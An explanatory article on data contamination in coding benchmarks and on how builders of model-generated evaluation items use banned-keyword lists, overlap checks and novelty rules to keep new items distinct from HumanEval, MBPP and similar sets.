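# Keeping model-generated evaluation items distinct from existing data: contamination, overlap checks and banned-keyword lists

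## What contamination is and how generated evaluations try to avoid it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. Each item is a question or task with a reference answer or a set of tests for marking it. The score is supposed to reflect ability, which assumes that the model was not trained on the items. This assumption often fails because language models learn from text and code gathered in bulk from the web, where most benchmarks also appear, and the score then partly measures memory.

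One response to contamination is to have a language model, the generator, write new items to measure the ability of the tested model. But the generator learned from much the same web text as the tested model, and without further instructions it may well produce an old item with the names changed. Evaluation builders therefore ban certain words, search for copied text and set rules for how new an item must be. Code is a good area for studying these precautions because computers can mark the answers and the best-known benchmarks are old and widely copied.

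### Coding benchmarks

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 Python problems, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The model is given the first line of a function and a docstring, a comment explaining what the function should do, and writes the rest. In one easy problem, the function must add 1 to every number in a list. Each problem has an average of 7.7 unit tests, each of which runs the function on some input and compares the output with the correct one. An answer passes only if it passes every test. Chen and colleagues preferred this to comparing the answer with a reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job.

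Researchers usually report results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw n attempts per problem, count the c that pass, and average 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 1, the expression equals c/n, the share of attempts that pass.

MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, came out at about the same time. Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 tasks, as Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) describe in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. Each task has a short description, usually one sentence, with a reference solution and three tests. The median solution is five lines long. Item 297 is typical: "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." A test might give the function [1, [2, [3, 4]]]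 and require it to return [1, 2, 3, 4].

Codeforces is a website that runs rated contests with difficult programming problems. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *CodeElo* that the site accepts a program only if it passes all the tests within a time limit, and that it keeps the full tests hidden. About 30% of the problems have more than one correct output and need a special judge, a program that checks answers to that one problem. Researchers can submit a model's programs to the site, as Quan and colleagues did with a bot, or make their own tests. *When Elo Lies* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model writes the tests. Tests made outside the site tend to be weaker. For CodeContests, an older problem collection, Quan and colleagues cite figures suggesting that about 4% of programs that pass every supplied test are still wrong and about 42% are too slow. Anyone who generates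 new items has the same problem if the generator also writes the tests.

### Contamination, exact duplicates and semantic duplicates

The simplest definition of contamination is that the training and test data share at least one element. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) write this as D_train ∩ D_test ≠ ∅ in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*. Read literally, this excludes a reworded test item, because it is a different element. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) uses a wider definition, which counts any leak that signals the correct answer to at least one test example. This includes paraphrases and copies with parts removed or material added.

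A definition close to theirs suits generated evaluations best. Contamination means that a model's training data contains evaluation items or material that gives away their answers. For example, a model is contaminated with respect to MBPP 297 if its training data includes a forum page that quotes the problem with a working function underneath.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exact duplicates from semantic duplicates. An exact duplicate is a text that contains the item word for word, apart from formatting. For example, a copy of the MBPP data file in a repository is an exact duplicate of item 297 and of the other 973 items. A semantic duplicate is worded differently, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the item.

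Their example of a semantic duplicate concerns item 297. It comes from Dolmino, part of the published training data of the model Olmo 3. The text is a function with a comment that describes the input as a list that may contain other lists, and the output as a flattened list of all the elements. It doesn't contain the MBPP sentence, and its code is different too. The MBPP solution keeps a stack of lists that it still has to unpack, while the Dolmino function calls itself on each inner list. A programmer who has learned either solution can do the task.

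A training problem that asks for more than the evaluation item counts as a duplicate, because solving it also solves the item, but an easier problem that covers only part of the item does not.

It is debatable how much of this counts as contamination. Palavalli and colleagues exclude "prior task understanding", which is skill at a kind of task that a model learned from legitimate sources. For example, flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a model that learned Python from the web has very likely seen it done, which could be considered ordinary learning. But for an evaluation meant to show how a model copes with unfamiliar tasks, it hardly matters whether the familiarity came from a leaked file or a tutorial, so the wider definition of a duplicate seems right. Avoiding duplicates in this wider sense is also much harder. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate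 of every MBPP item they searched for.

### How items reach the training data

Copied repositories are the most obvious route to contamination. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub for the text of each HumanEval problem. The least copied problem had 43 hits, and the median was 99. Many hits were exact duplicates from forks of the original dataset. Developers who collect training code from GitHub also collect these copies.

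Blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups also reproduce benchmark problems, keeping the structure but changing the wording, as Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) point out in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* People often publish solutions to contest problems. By 2021, Chen and colleagues knew of more than ten public repositories with solutions to Codeforces problems, which is one reason they wrote HumanEval by hand. A recent release date does not protect a benchmark for long, because new benchmarks spread quickly into repositories, forums and derivative datasets, according to Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*.

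Benchmark items can end up by mistake in fine-tuning sets, the smaller, curated collections developers use to train a model further after the main run, for instance to make it follow instructions. Spiesberger and colleagues found that one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning sets contained exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this. Matton and colleagues describe a less visible variant, in which outside evaluators send benchmark questions to a commercial model and the provider then samples its usage logs for new training data, which ends up including the questions, sometimes reworded.

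Synthetic data is training material written by a model. Typically, developers have a model answer many programming prompts, discard the answers that fail tests, and train the next model on the rest. Matton and colleagues noticed that many problems in one popular synthetic set, evol-instruct, closely resemble HumanEval problems, and they suggest two possible explanations. Benchmark items may have leaked into the pipeline, perhaps as examples in a prompt, or there may be so few different short, self-contained programming problems that a set of 100,000 covers most of them. The second explanation would also make it hard to generate new short tasks, because the model would have to find them within the same small range of problems.

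Some benchmarks consist of material that was public from the start. SWE-bench takes its tasks from resolved bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, so the correct fixes were online before the benchmark existed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a curated version, SWE-bench Verified, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the fixes (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It recommended SWE-bench Pro, which also draws on the history of existing projects, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will build benchmarks specifically for testing models.

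### Why generate new items

People can write new items. For a benchmark called LBPP, Matton and colleagues asked annotators with competitive programming experience for original problems, checked by hand that each was hard to find on the web, and threw out about a third of the suggestions, which left 161. But a model can draft thousands of items in an afternoon, and a benchmark builder can generate a new set whenever the old one has leaked.

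The alternatives also have drawbacks. Keeping a benchmark private prevents leaks but makes independent verification harder, and constant updating makes it difficult to compare this year's models with last year's, as Al-Lawati and colleagues point out. Another approach in the survey by Cheng and colleagues is to have a model reword existing items without changing their meaning. This removes exact duplicates, but a paraphrase of an MBPP item is almost by definition a semantic duplicate, so a model that has learned the original has an advantage on the new version. Writing new items may avoid this problem, provided they really do differ from existing ones.

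### Cleaning a corpus and protecting new items

Decontamination means finding and removing overlap between evaluation items and other data. A developer cleaning a training corpus searches it for items from known benchmarks and deletes the documents that match. An evaluation builder compares newly written items with existing data and discards or rewrites the items that match. Both use the same tools, and much of the evidence on how well the tools work comes from cleaning corpora.

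That evidence may not fully apply to generated items that have passed a banned-word filter. Nobody tried to disguise most of the copies in a training corpus, but the filter has already removed the generated duplicates with the most recognisable wording. The duplicates that remain are probably harder to spot than the average duplicate in a corpus.

The builder's job is easier in one respect, because the generator can replace any rejected item. It is harder to know what to compare the items with. Spiesberger and colleagues could search for duplicates in Olmo 3's training data only because its developers had published it. For most leading models the training data is secret, so the builder has to use a substitute, such as public benchmarks or web search results. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and they treat their count as a lower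 bound because a search engine does not mirror a training corpus.

They also tested the models directly by masking part of a question and checking whether the model could restore it. This works without access to the training data, but it detects only remembered wording, so it can't show whether a model learned the solution to a newly written item from a semantic duplicate. A builder who finds no match has therefore shown that an item differs from the stand-in for the training data, but not that it differs from what the tested model has seen.

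### A running example

Suppose a team asks a model for 500 short Python tasks that must differ from everything in HumanEval and MBPP. One of the items to stay clear of is MBPP 297, the list-flattening task. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the reference set, the existing items and documents from which the new tasks must differ; here it is the 164 HumanEval problems and the 974 MBPP tasks.
2. Write a banned-keyword list of words and phrases that no new task may contain, for which "flatten" and "nested list" are natural candidates.
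3. Enforce the list, by putting it in the generator's instructions, by filtering what the generator writes, or both.
4. Check for overlap by searching the new tasks for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that also occur in the reference set.
5. Look for reworded duplicates with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and have a person or a model judge the closest pairs.
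6. Require novelty, by setting a rule for how much a task must differ from the reference set and rejecting those that fall short.
7. Test the finished set on models, looking for signs that they are recalling answers.

Suppose the generator writes this task: "Some elements of a list may themselves be lists. Return every value in order, with no inner lists left." The task contains neither "flatten" nor "nested list" and shares no three-word sequence with the MBPP sentence, so it passes steps 3 and 4. But the solution to MBPP 297 also solves this task.

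## Why models trained on public code can reproduce benchmark items

### How training rewards recall

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position in a training document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that really comes next more likely. For a document with tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, training tries to lower the loss

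L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

The loss on a document reaches zero only if the model gives every token a probability of 1, which means it has memorized the document. For most documents, the model can lower its total loss more easily by learning general patterns, such as Python syntax or the usual way to write a loop, which also help with millions of other documents. But a document that occurs m times in the training data adds its loss to the total m times, so memorizing it lowers the total m times as much as if it occurred once.

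Public code contains many copies of benchmark items, including dozens of GitHub copies of each HumanEval problem. The format also makes the solutions easy to reproduce, because in a copy of the dataset the reference solution comes soon after the prompt. The tested model is therefore given the opening of a text that may have appeared dozens of times in its training data, and the most likely continuation is the answer.

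### How recall grows and fades

Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, measured this kind of recall directly. They collected Python files with at least five duplicates on GitHub and cut random 150-token passages from them. They gave the first 100 tokens of each passage to CodeGen-2B-Mono, a mid-sized code model, and kept 1,000 passages whose last 50 tokens it reproduced exactly. They then made the test harder by prompting various models with only the middle 50 tokens.

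The smallest CodeGen-Mono model, with about 0.36 billion parameters, completed 10% of the passages exactly, and the largest, with 16 billion, completed 47%. The selection favoured passages that a CodeGen model could already recall, so these rates don't apply to code in general. The difference between sizes is more informative, at about 22 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

Studies of ordinary text suggest a similar relation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that recall grows log-linearly with model size, number of duplicates and prompt length, so multiplying any of these by ten adds a roughly constant number of percentage points. A survey, *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), puts the gain at 19 points for a tenfold increase in model size. It also cites a comparison of two models with 1.3 billion parameters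 each. The model trained on the test passages recalled 40% of them, while the one trained on different data completed only 6%, so good guessing explains only a small part of the recall.

The evidence on duplicates is less consistent. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirms the log-linear growth, but when the 2022 study repeated its analysis on other models, only the relation with model size clearly held. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), another survey, treats whether duplication affects code and prose differently as an open question.

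Removing duplicates from the training data sometimes reduces memorisation. The 2025 survey cites models that produced a tenth as much memorised output after training on data without exact and near duplicates. But Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw almost no benefit in Pythia, a family of open models trained both with and without deduplication. The largest Pythia model they tested recalled 73% of a set of text passages, and its deduplicated counterpart recalled 72%. One of their explanations is that the deduplication worked on whole files, so it missed passages that recur in otherwise different files. Benchmark problems often recur this way, for example as one function in a long file of practice solutions.

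A model can lose memorized text when later training no longer includes it. The CodeGen models were trained in three stages, first on a general collection of text, then on code in several languages, and finally on Python alone. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested the 2B model on text passages from the first stage. It completed 58% of them after that stage, 31% after the second and 20% after the third. Over the same period, the share of Python passages it completed rose from 8% to 20% to 30%, probably because the later stages included many of the same files again.

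### HumanEval and MBPP

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two open training corpora for the reference solutions of both benchmarks. The corpora were the Pile, a general collection that includes code from GitHub, and StarCoderData, the code collection behind the StarCoder models. They slid a window the length of the reference solution over each file and scored the similarity by edit distance, the number of characters that would have to change for the two to match. They then compared the 500 closest programs with the solution using a plagiarism detector based on program structure, which ignores variable names. They kept the higher of the two scores and treated a score of 100 as meaning that the training data contained the solution.

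By this measure, the Pile contained solutions to 3.6% of the MBPP problems and 12.2% of the HumanEval problems. StarCoderData contained solutions to 20.8% and 18.9%, although its developers had already filtered out exact textual matches with both benchmarks. When Riddell and colleagues dropped the matched problems, the score of the largest StarCoderBase model fell from 41.6% to 33.8% on MBPP and from 30.5% to 22.6% on HumanEval.

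People may copy easy problems more often than hard ones, so a model could do better on the matched problems even without having seen them. Riddell and colleagues checked for this by giving the same problems to a model trained on the other corpus.

| Model | Training corpus | 104 MBPP problems with a match in StarCoderData | Other 396 MBPP problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | StarCoderData | 71.2% | 33.8% |
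| CodeGen-NL-16B | The Pile | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The matched problems seem to be harder than average for a model trained on the Pile, so the StarCoder model's advantage on them probably comes from its training data. The check is less informative for HumanEval because the CodeGen model had probably also seen solutions to about half of the matched problems. Of the 31 problems with a match in StarCoderData, 16 also have one in the Pile.

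A later search of StarCoder's training data produced much lower figures. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with that data and found that only 1.8% of HumanEval and 0.4% of MBPP had leaked. A fast automatic method found candidate pairs, then programmers inspected each pair by hand and confirmed 28% as duplicates.

The difference probably comes from the automatic step. It splits the benchmark item and the training file into 2-grams and computes their Jaccard similarity, the number of 2-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. The programmers then review pairs that score above 0.7. An exact copy of a five-line MBPP solution in a 200-line file would score close to zero, which is why Riddell and colleagues chose a sliding window. The low figures therefore don't show that HumanEval and MBPP are nearly clean. The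 method is better at finding copies of whole files, such as those of QuixBugs, a set of 40 short buggy programs. All 40 had leaked because the training data included a copy of the QuixBugs repository.

Zhou and colleagues also compared scores on APPS, a large collection of contest-style problems. StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of the leaked test problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. The leaked group has at most 108 problems, and this comparison, unlike the one in the table, does not control for difficulty. The result also shows that a model can fail on most of the problems in its training data.

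### Synthetic data, model selection and LBPP

A benchmark can influence a model in ways that searching a corpus for solutions doesn't reveal. Matton and colleagues added evol-instruct, the synthetic training set with many HumanEval-like problems, to the fine-tuning data of one of their company's models. The model's score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP, but didn't change on LBPP, their new handwritten benchmark. This suggests that the synthetic data helped the model solve HumanEval-like problems without making it a better programmer overall. LBPP is harder, though, so the extra training might instead have helped with easy problems of any kind.

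Matton and colleagues also describe how a score can be inflated without a leak. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and choose one to release. If they choose the one with the best HumanEval score, part of its lead is luck or a peculiar fit to those 164 problems. Matton and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. It isn't contamination in the sense used here, because no benchmark item enters the training data.

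All 28 models tested did worse on LBPP than on HumanEval. GPT-4o scored 90% on HumanEval and 63% on LBPP. The lower scores alone are weak evidence of contamination, because the annotators were told to write problems that a strong model couldn't solve. The rankings also changed. Mistral Large came first on HumanEval and fifth on LBPP, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. This may be because some models were closer to HumanEval in their training or selection than others, although a change in difficulty can also reorder models with similar scores.

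### Problems from before and after the training cutoff

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date. Problems that appeared later can't be in it, which creates a natural experiment even when the developer keeps the data secret. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) uses Codeforces problems to test whether models do better on problems that appear more often on GitHub, and whether this changes at the cutoff.

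For GPT-4, the regression value for presence on GitHub is 1.044 for problems released before the cutoff and 0.998 for those released after it, where 1 means no association. So GPT-4 did better on more widely copied problems only when they were old enough to be in its training data. If the widely copied problems were just easier, the association should have continued after the cutoff. The contrast is much weaker for GPT-3.5-Turbo, with values of 1.025 and 1.014.

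An advantage of the method is that nobody needs to search the training data or define a duplicate. Some benchmarks now apply the same idea by using only recent problems. But a problem can be new to the website and still resemble an old one, so a late publication date only rules out a leak of that particular item.

### Fixes from open-source repositories

Contamination is harder to judge in SWE-bench, because its tasks come from popular repositories. A model trained on the code of Django, a widely used web framework, can navigate that code more easily. This familiarity could be legitimate knowledge, like that of a developer who has worked on the project before. Most of the experiments on SWE-bench try to separate it from memory of the fix for the bug being tested.

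In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a repository's name and the text of a bug report, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. On SWE-bench Verified, the models named a correct file in up to 76% of cases. Some reports mention the file, so Liang and colleagues also calculated accuracy without those reports. OpenAI's o3 then reached 70% on SWE-bench Verified, 63% on other SWE-bench tasks, 50% on mostly newer bug reports from the same repositories and 47% on tasks from other popular Python projects.

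The fall from 70% to 50% within the same repositories suggests that o3 had memorized particular bugs as well as the general layout of the code. Another possible explanation is that some of the newer reports are about files that didn't exist when o3 was trained.

In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the bug report and the rest of the file. They measured the share of 5-grams in each answer that also occurred in the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It was 18.2% on the newer reports and about the same on a benchmark of handwritten tasks from other repositories. In a third test, the models saw only the lines of code before each change. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. This result is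 harder to interpret because some blocks may be short enough to guess and the test had no comparison group of newer tasks.

OpenAI tested whether models had memorized SWE-bench Verified tasks by having GPT-5 question them. GPT-5 was given the details of each task, including the fix, and could question a model for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much the answers revealed beyond what GPT-5 had disclosed. The three models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, came from different companies, and each reproduced details of some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's identifier and supplied the wording of the bug report and the fix, with the correct line numbers. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the audit shows that all three models had memorized details of some tasks, but not how common this is.

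The same audit shows how even a partial memory can raise a score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an edit_only parameter that wasn't in the task description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model still had to write the code, but it had a detail that was missing from the description.

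In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models benefit from familiarity with a repository. They disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the parts near the bug. The programs behaved as before and still contained the bug. The four models they tested, including GPT-5.1, had solve rates 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points lower on the disguised version. Renaming lowered solve rates more than any other single change.

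A disguise could make any task harder, so the experiment was repeated with tasks from March 2026, which were newer than the models. On these tasks, the disguise didn't lower the success rate, although the models needed more steps. This is good evidence that part of the score on SWE-bench Verified depends on familiarity. It is less clear whether the models remembered the fixes or only knew the repositories well, since the newer tasks may come from less famous projects.

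Chen, Yang and colleagues also had experts reveal each bug report piece by piece and look for details that the model couldn't have got from the prompt. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, but this includes cases in which the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project might guess. The share was above 18% for recall of lines of the fix or details of the tests. Zhou and colleagues had found duplicates of 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in StarCoder's training data, which ends in 2022, and there has been more time since then for copies to enter the training data of current models.

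### Experiments in which contamination had little effect

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions up to 144 times into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio given by the Chinchilla rule, even a few copies raised the score. Training on more than five times as much data could erase the effect of even 144 copies. Developers now commonly train well beyond that ratio.

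Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence*, also added test items to training data on purpose. They trained two small models from scratch, with and without the test items, and then fine-tuned them on up to 100,000 examples of the task, such as translating Java into C#. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones. Without fine-tuning, however, contamination raised the BLEU score of one of the models, GPT-2, by 54% on average. BLEU measures how many n-grams of the output also occur in the reference answer.

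The researchers couldn't repeat the training of two larger models, LLaMA and StarCoder, so they took functions from the models' published training data and made slightly altered versions, for example by renaming fieldName to fieldIdentifier. The models scored about 13% higher on the originals when the training data had contained the question and its answer together. There was no significant difference when it had contained only the question, only the answer, or both in separate places.

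This is probably consistent with the large effect that Riddell and colleagues found when they searched only for answers. Developers usually write a function's description directly above its code, and a copied HumanEval file preserves that order, so many of the matching solutions in the corpora were probably next to a description. Riddell and colleagues also found cases in which this was unlikely. One MBPP problem asks for the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution returns n − 1. StarCoderBase's training data contained equivalent code at least ten times, but the model still got the problem wrong. Code that subtracts 1 occurs in all sorts of programs, so little connected it with this question.

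Timing explains much of the rest. The experiments with CodeGen and by Bordt and colleagues suggest that a model may forget a question that appears only near the start of a long training run. But copies of popular benchmarks are scattered throughout the data, so the model is trained on them repeatedly. Some also appear in fine-tuning sets, and little training follows that could make the model forget them. People today usually evaluate large models as released, without the heavy fine-tuning used in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The recall that OpenAI found in three companies' models shows that long training hasn't removed the problem in practice.

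Contamination is therefore most likely to raise a score when the model is large and the question and answer appear together, either in many copies or late in training. HumanEval, MBPP and SWE-bench meet most of these conditions. An exercise that appeared once on a forum probably doesn't, so a builder with limited time can worry less about it.

### What this means for generated items

The generator was trained on the same public code as the models in these experiments. If a team asks it for a short Python task with a one-sentence description, a solution and three tests, the request describes an MBPP item almost exactly. The generator is then more likely to produce text that often followed similar text in its training data, which favours widely copied problems. It has no record of the sources of its training text, so it may present an old problem as new, and an instruction to be original doesn't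 give it a way to check.

Most of the evidence that models return old items when asked for new ones is indirect, because the experiments measured how well models answer or complete old items. The most direct evidence comes from Matton and colleagues, who gave a commercial model fragments of HumanEval prompts that were too vague to determine the task. The model responded with the exact reference solutions. The HumanEval-like problems in evol-instruct may be further examples, or they may be coincidences.

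Using a generator from a different company than the tested model doesn't solve the problem, because their training data may include the same source. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared 13 models from three families and found that 12 of them could reproduce the same 73 passages out of 1,000. The overlap was even greater within a family, where the largest CodeGen-Mono model reproduced 93% of the passages that the smallest one did. If a generator produces the list-flattening task because MBPP 297 appears many times in its training data, the task probably appears many times in the tested model's training data too.

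A larger generator may write better tasks, but it has also memorised more text, including text that is not widely copied. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) separates memorised passages that occur very often or follow a predictable pattern from rarer, less predictable ones. The rarer kind made up 4.5% of what a model with 70 million parameters had memorised and 11.3% for one with 12 billion. A generated task could therefore come from a university course page or a small repository. The team in the running example would miss such a copy because it compares its 500 tasks only with HumanEval and MBPP.

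## Choosing what goes on a banned-keyword list

### Choosing the reference set

The team in the running example has chosen HumanEval and MBPP as its reference set, but item 297 suggests that this set is too narrow. The tutorial site w3resource has an exercise that reads "Write a Python program to flatten a given nested list structure." Its solution shares the function name flatten_list and the odd variable name c_num with the MBPP solution. One probably derives from the other, or both from a common source. If other MBPP tasks also resemble public exercises, the same sites probably contain many similar problems that never entered a benchmark, and a generator may be just as likely to reproduce them. A reference set for short Python tasks should therefore include public exercise collections. It should also include the generator's earlier tasks, since the generator may repeat itself.

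Overlap checks can cover millions of documents, but a banned-keyword list has to be more selective. The 1,138 problems in HumanEval and MBPP use much of the ordinary vocabulary of beginners' Python, and a generator that had to avoid all of it could write almost nothing. One option is to start with the most widely copied problems, which models are probably most likely to recall. Another is to have the generator write a few hundred tasks without a list and see which existing problems it reproduces.

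### Types of entry

An entry can be as narrow as one function name or as broad as a whole topic. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Type of entry | Example | What it catches | What it misses | Good items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset or repository name | MBPP, Django | Copies that include a header or name the project | Most copies of short problems, which rarely name their source | Almost none for a dataset, many for a popular repository |
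| Function name | flatten_list | Copies, and rewordings that keep the name | The same task under another name | Few for a specific name, many for one like "add" |
| Distinctive phrase | "given nested list structure" | Copies with changes elsewhere in the text | Any rewording of the phrase | Almost none |
| Story element | A character or setting in a contest problem | Copies that keep the story | The same problem with a new story | Few |
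| Topic or algorithm | "flatten", "palindrome" | Copies, and rewordings that use the usual term | Descriptions that avoid the term | Every new task that uses the term |

Banning dataset and repository names does little to prevent overlap in short tasks, but it helps more for evaluations like SWE-bench, which draws on a small number of projects. A ban on "Django" keeps out old bug reports that mention Django, but it also keeps out any new task that mentions it.

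A generator can easily change story elements. In one early Codeforces problem, the task is to decide whether a watermelon can be divided into two parts that each weigh an even number of kilos. If "watermelon" is on the list, the generator can write the same problem about a cheese. The ban may then do harm, because later text searches are less likely to find the disguised version.

Topic words are the most likely to catch rewordings of existing items, because people tend to describe a standard exercise by its standard name. They also exclude the most valid new items. Bans on solution techniques, such as recursion, exclude even more and are better treated as a novelty requirement.

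### Handwritten lists

Many published keyword lists serve purposes other than keeping items distinct, but they show how such lists work. An early example comes from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-3 to write instructions for training a model, starting from 175 handwritten tasks. A new instruction was kept only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual score is 2L/(m + n).

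The MBPP sentence has 10 words, the w3resource sentence has 11, and they share 9. They score 18/21, or 0.86, so the rule would reject one as a copy of the other. The reworded task from the running example, which asks for every value "with no inner lists left", scores 0.14 against the MBPP sentence and would pass.

Wang and colleagues used a similarity threshold to keep instructions distinct. They also excluded instructions containing words such as "image", "picture" and "graph", because language models usually couldn't carry out those tasks.

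Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) adapted this method for *Alpaca*, an early instruction-following model. Their code, published under the name tatsu-lab, lists 18 banned keywords, including "graph", "map" and "file". In a set of programming tasks, banning these words would exclude many graph algorithms, questions about Python's map function and most work with files. Anyone who reuses a list should check every entry against the new subject.

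The code also rejects instructions that begin with "Write a program". According to a comment in the code, the model tended to add these words to existing instructions, so this rule does target recycled items. But it applies only to that exact opening, so the w3resource exercise, which begins "Write a Python program", would pass.

In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) applied a banned-keyword list to generated evaluation items. Each item describes someone who neglects a recommended practice in teaching, dietetics or caregiving, and the tested model must identify the practice. The list is meant to keep the description from giving away the answer. It blocks phrases such as "failed to" and "ignored the guideline", terms from the practices themselves, and everyday words such as "always", "support" and "plan". The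 researchers refined the list using expert feedback.

Experts reviewed 50 descriptions per subject from those that had passed the automatic checks, and accepted 96% overall. Most of the rejected descriptions contained subtle hints that the checks had missed, such as the phrase "aren't sufficient". A handwritten list mainly covers wording that the people who write it have already seen or thought of.

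### Entries derived from word statistics

A builder can also look for words that are unusually common in the reference set. Suppose a word occurs in a of the A reference items and in b of B comparison texts. A simple score is the ratio of the two rates:

r = [(a + 0.5)/(A + 1)] / [(b + 0.5)/(B + 1)].

The added constants prevent division by zero when the word never occurs in the comparison texts. A word found in 10 of 1,000 reference items and 20 of 10,000 comparison texts has a ratio of about 5.

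Which words count as distinctive depends on the comparison texts. Compared with newspaper articles, the most distinctive words in MBPP would include "function" and "list", which almost any programming evaluation needs. Other programming tasks make a better comparison because these words are common there too. A word that occurs in only one reference item can still score highly for distinctiveness, so the builder has to decide whether protecting that item is worth banning the word.

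In *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) used a classifier to choose which words to ban so that language models would paraphrase sentences in more varied ways. After a first round of paraphrases, they trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, to recognise the category of a text. They banned the three most significant words, excluding names, in the second round. An evaluation builder could train the same kind of classifier to distinguish reference items from other programming tasks.

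These taboo words led to a larger vocabulary than three randomly chosen ones in 19 of 30 comparisons and a smaller one in 3. Compared with having no taboo words, they increased the number of different words by only about 2% to 10%, which was not statistically significant.

Cegin and colleagues also checked half of the paraphrases by hand and found none that had changed the meaning. This result is more worrying for evaluation builders, because it shows that a model can follow an instruction to avoid the most telling words and still write the same thing. However, the prompts asked the models to preserve the meaning, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model has to write something new.

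A method from October 2026 uses embeddings. In *Gap Detection*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to make answers to open-ended questions less repetitive, for example when many people ask for a metaphor about time. They convert each of 20 existing answers into an embedding e_i of length 1 and calculate the centroid, which is the average direction:

c = Σe_i / ‖Σe_i‖.

They then take the 12 frequent words whose embeddings are closest to c and tell the generator to avoid them. Generators may not always follow such instructions.

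The full method reduced the average similarity between answers by 12.8% on five topics and by 10.8% on a set of 90 questions. It is unclear how much the forbidden words contributed, because the prompt also suggests concepts to use and sentence patterns to avoid, and Yu and colleagues didn't test the prompt without them. In a separate experiment, they replaced their search for unexplored ideas with random directions in the embedding space, and similarity fell by 10.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full method. This suggests that much of the reduction comes from the filtering and prompting, of which the forbidden words are only one part.

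The method may not transfer well to a mixed reference set. Twenty metaphors about time share a subject, so the words near their average are likely to be the clichés. The average of 1,138 assorted Python problems is probably close to words like "list", "string" and "number". A builder would have to group the reference items by topic first and find forbidden words for each group. Even then, the method selects words that are typical of a group even if they are also common in other programming tasks, so it would make sense to check the results against the ratio above.

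### Matching rules

The same list can reject very different items depending on how the filter matches its entries. The tatsu-lab code matches whole words and ignores case. Whole-word matching prevents "map" from matching "bitmap", but each form of a word needs its own entry. The list has both "image" and "images" but only "plot", so "plots" would pass.

Programming tasks also contain function and variable names. Most pattern-matching tools treat an underscore as part of a word, so a whole-word search for "flatten" doesn't find flatten_list. It also misses flattenList, a function that does the same job in a package for the Dart language on pub.dev.

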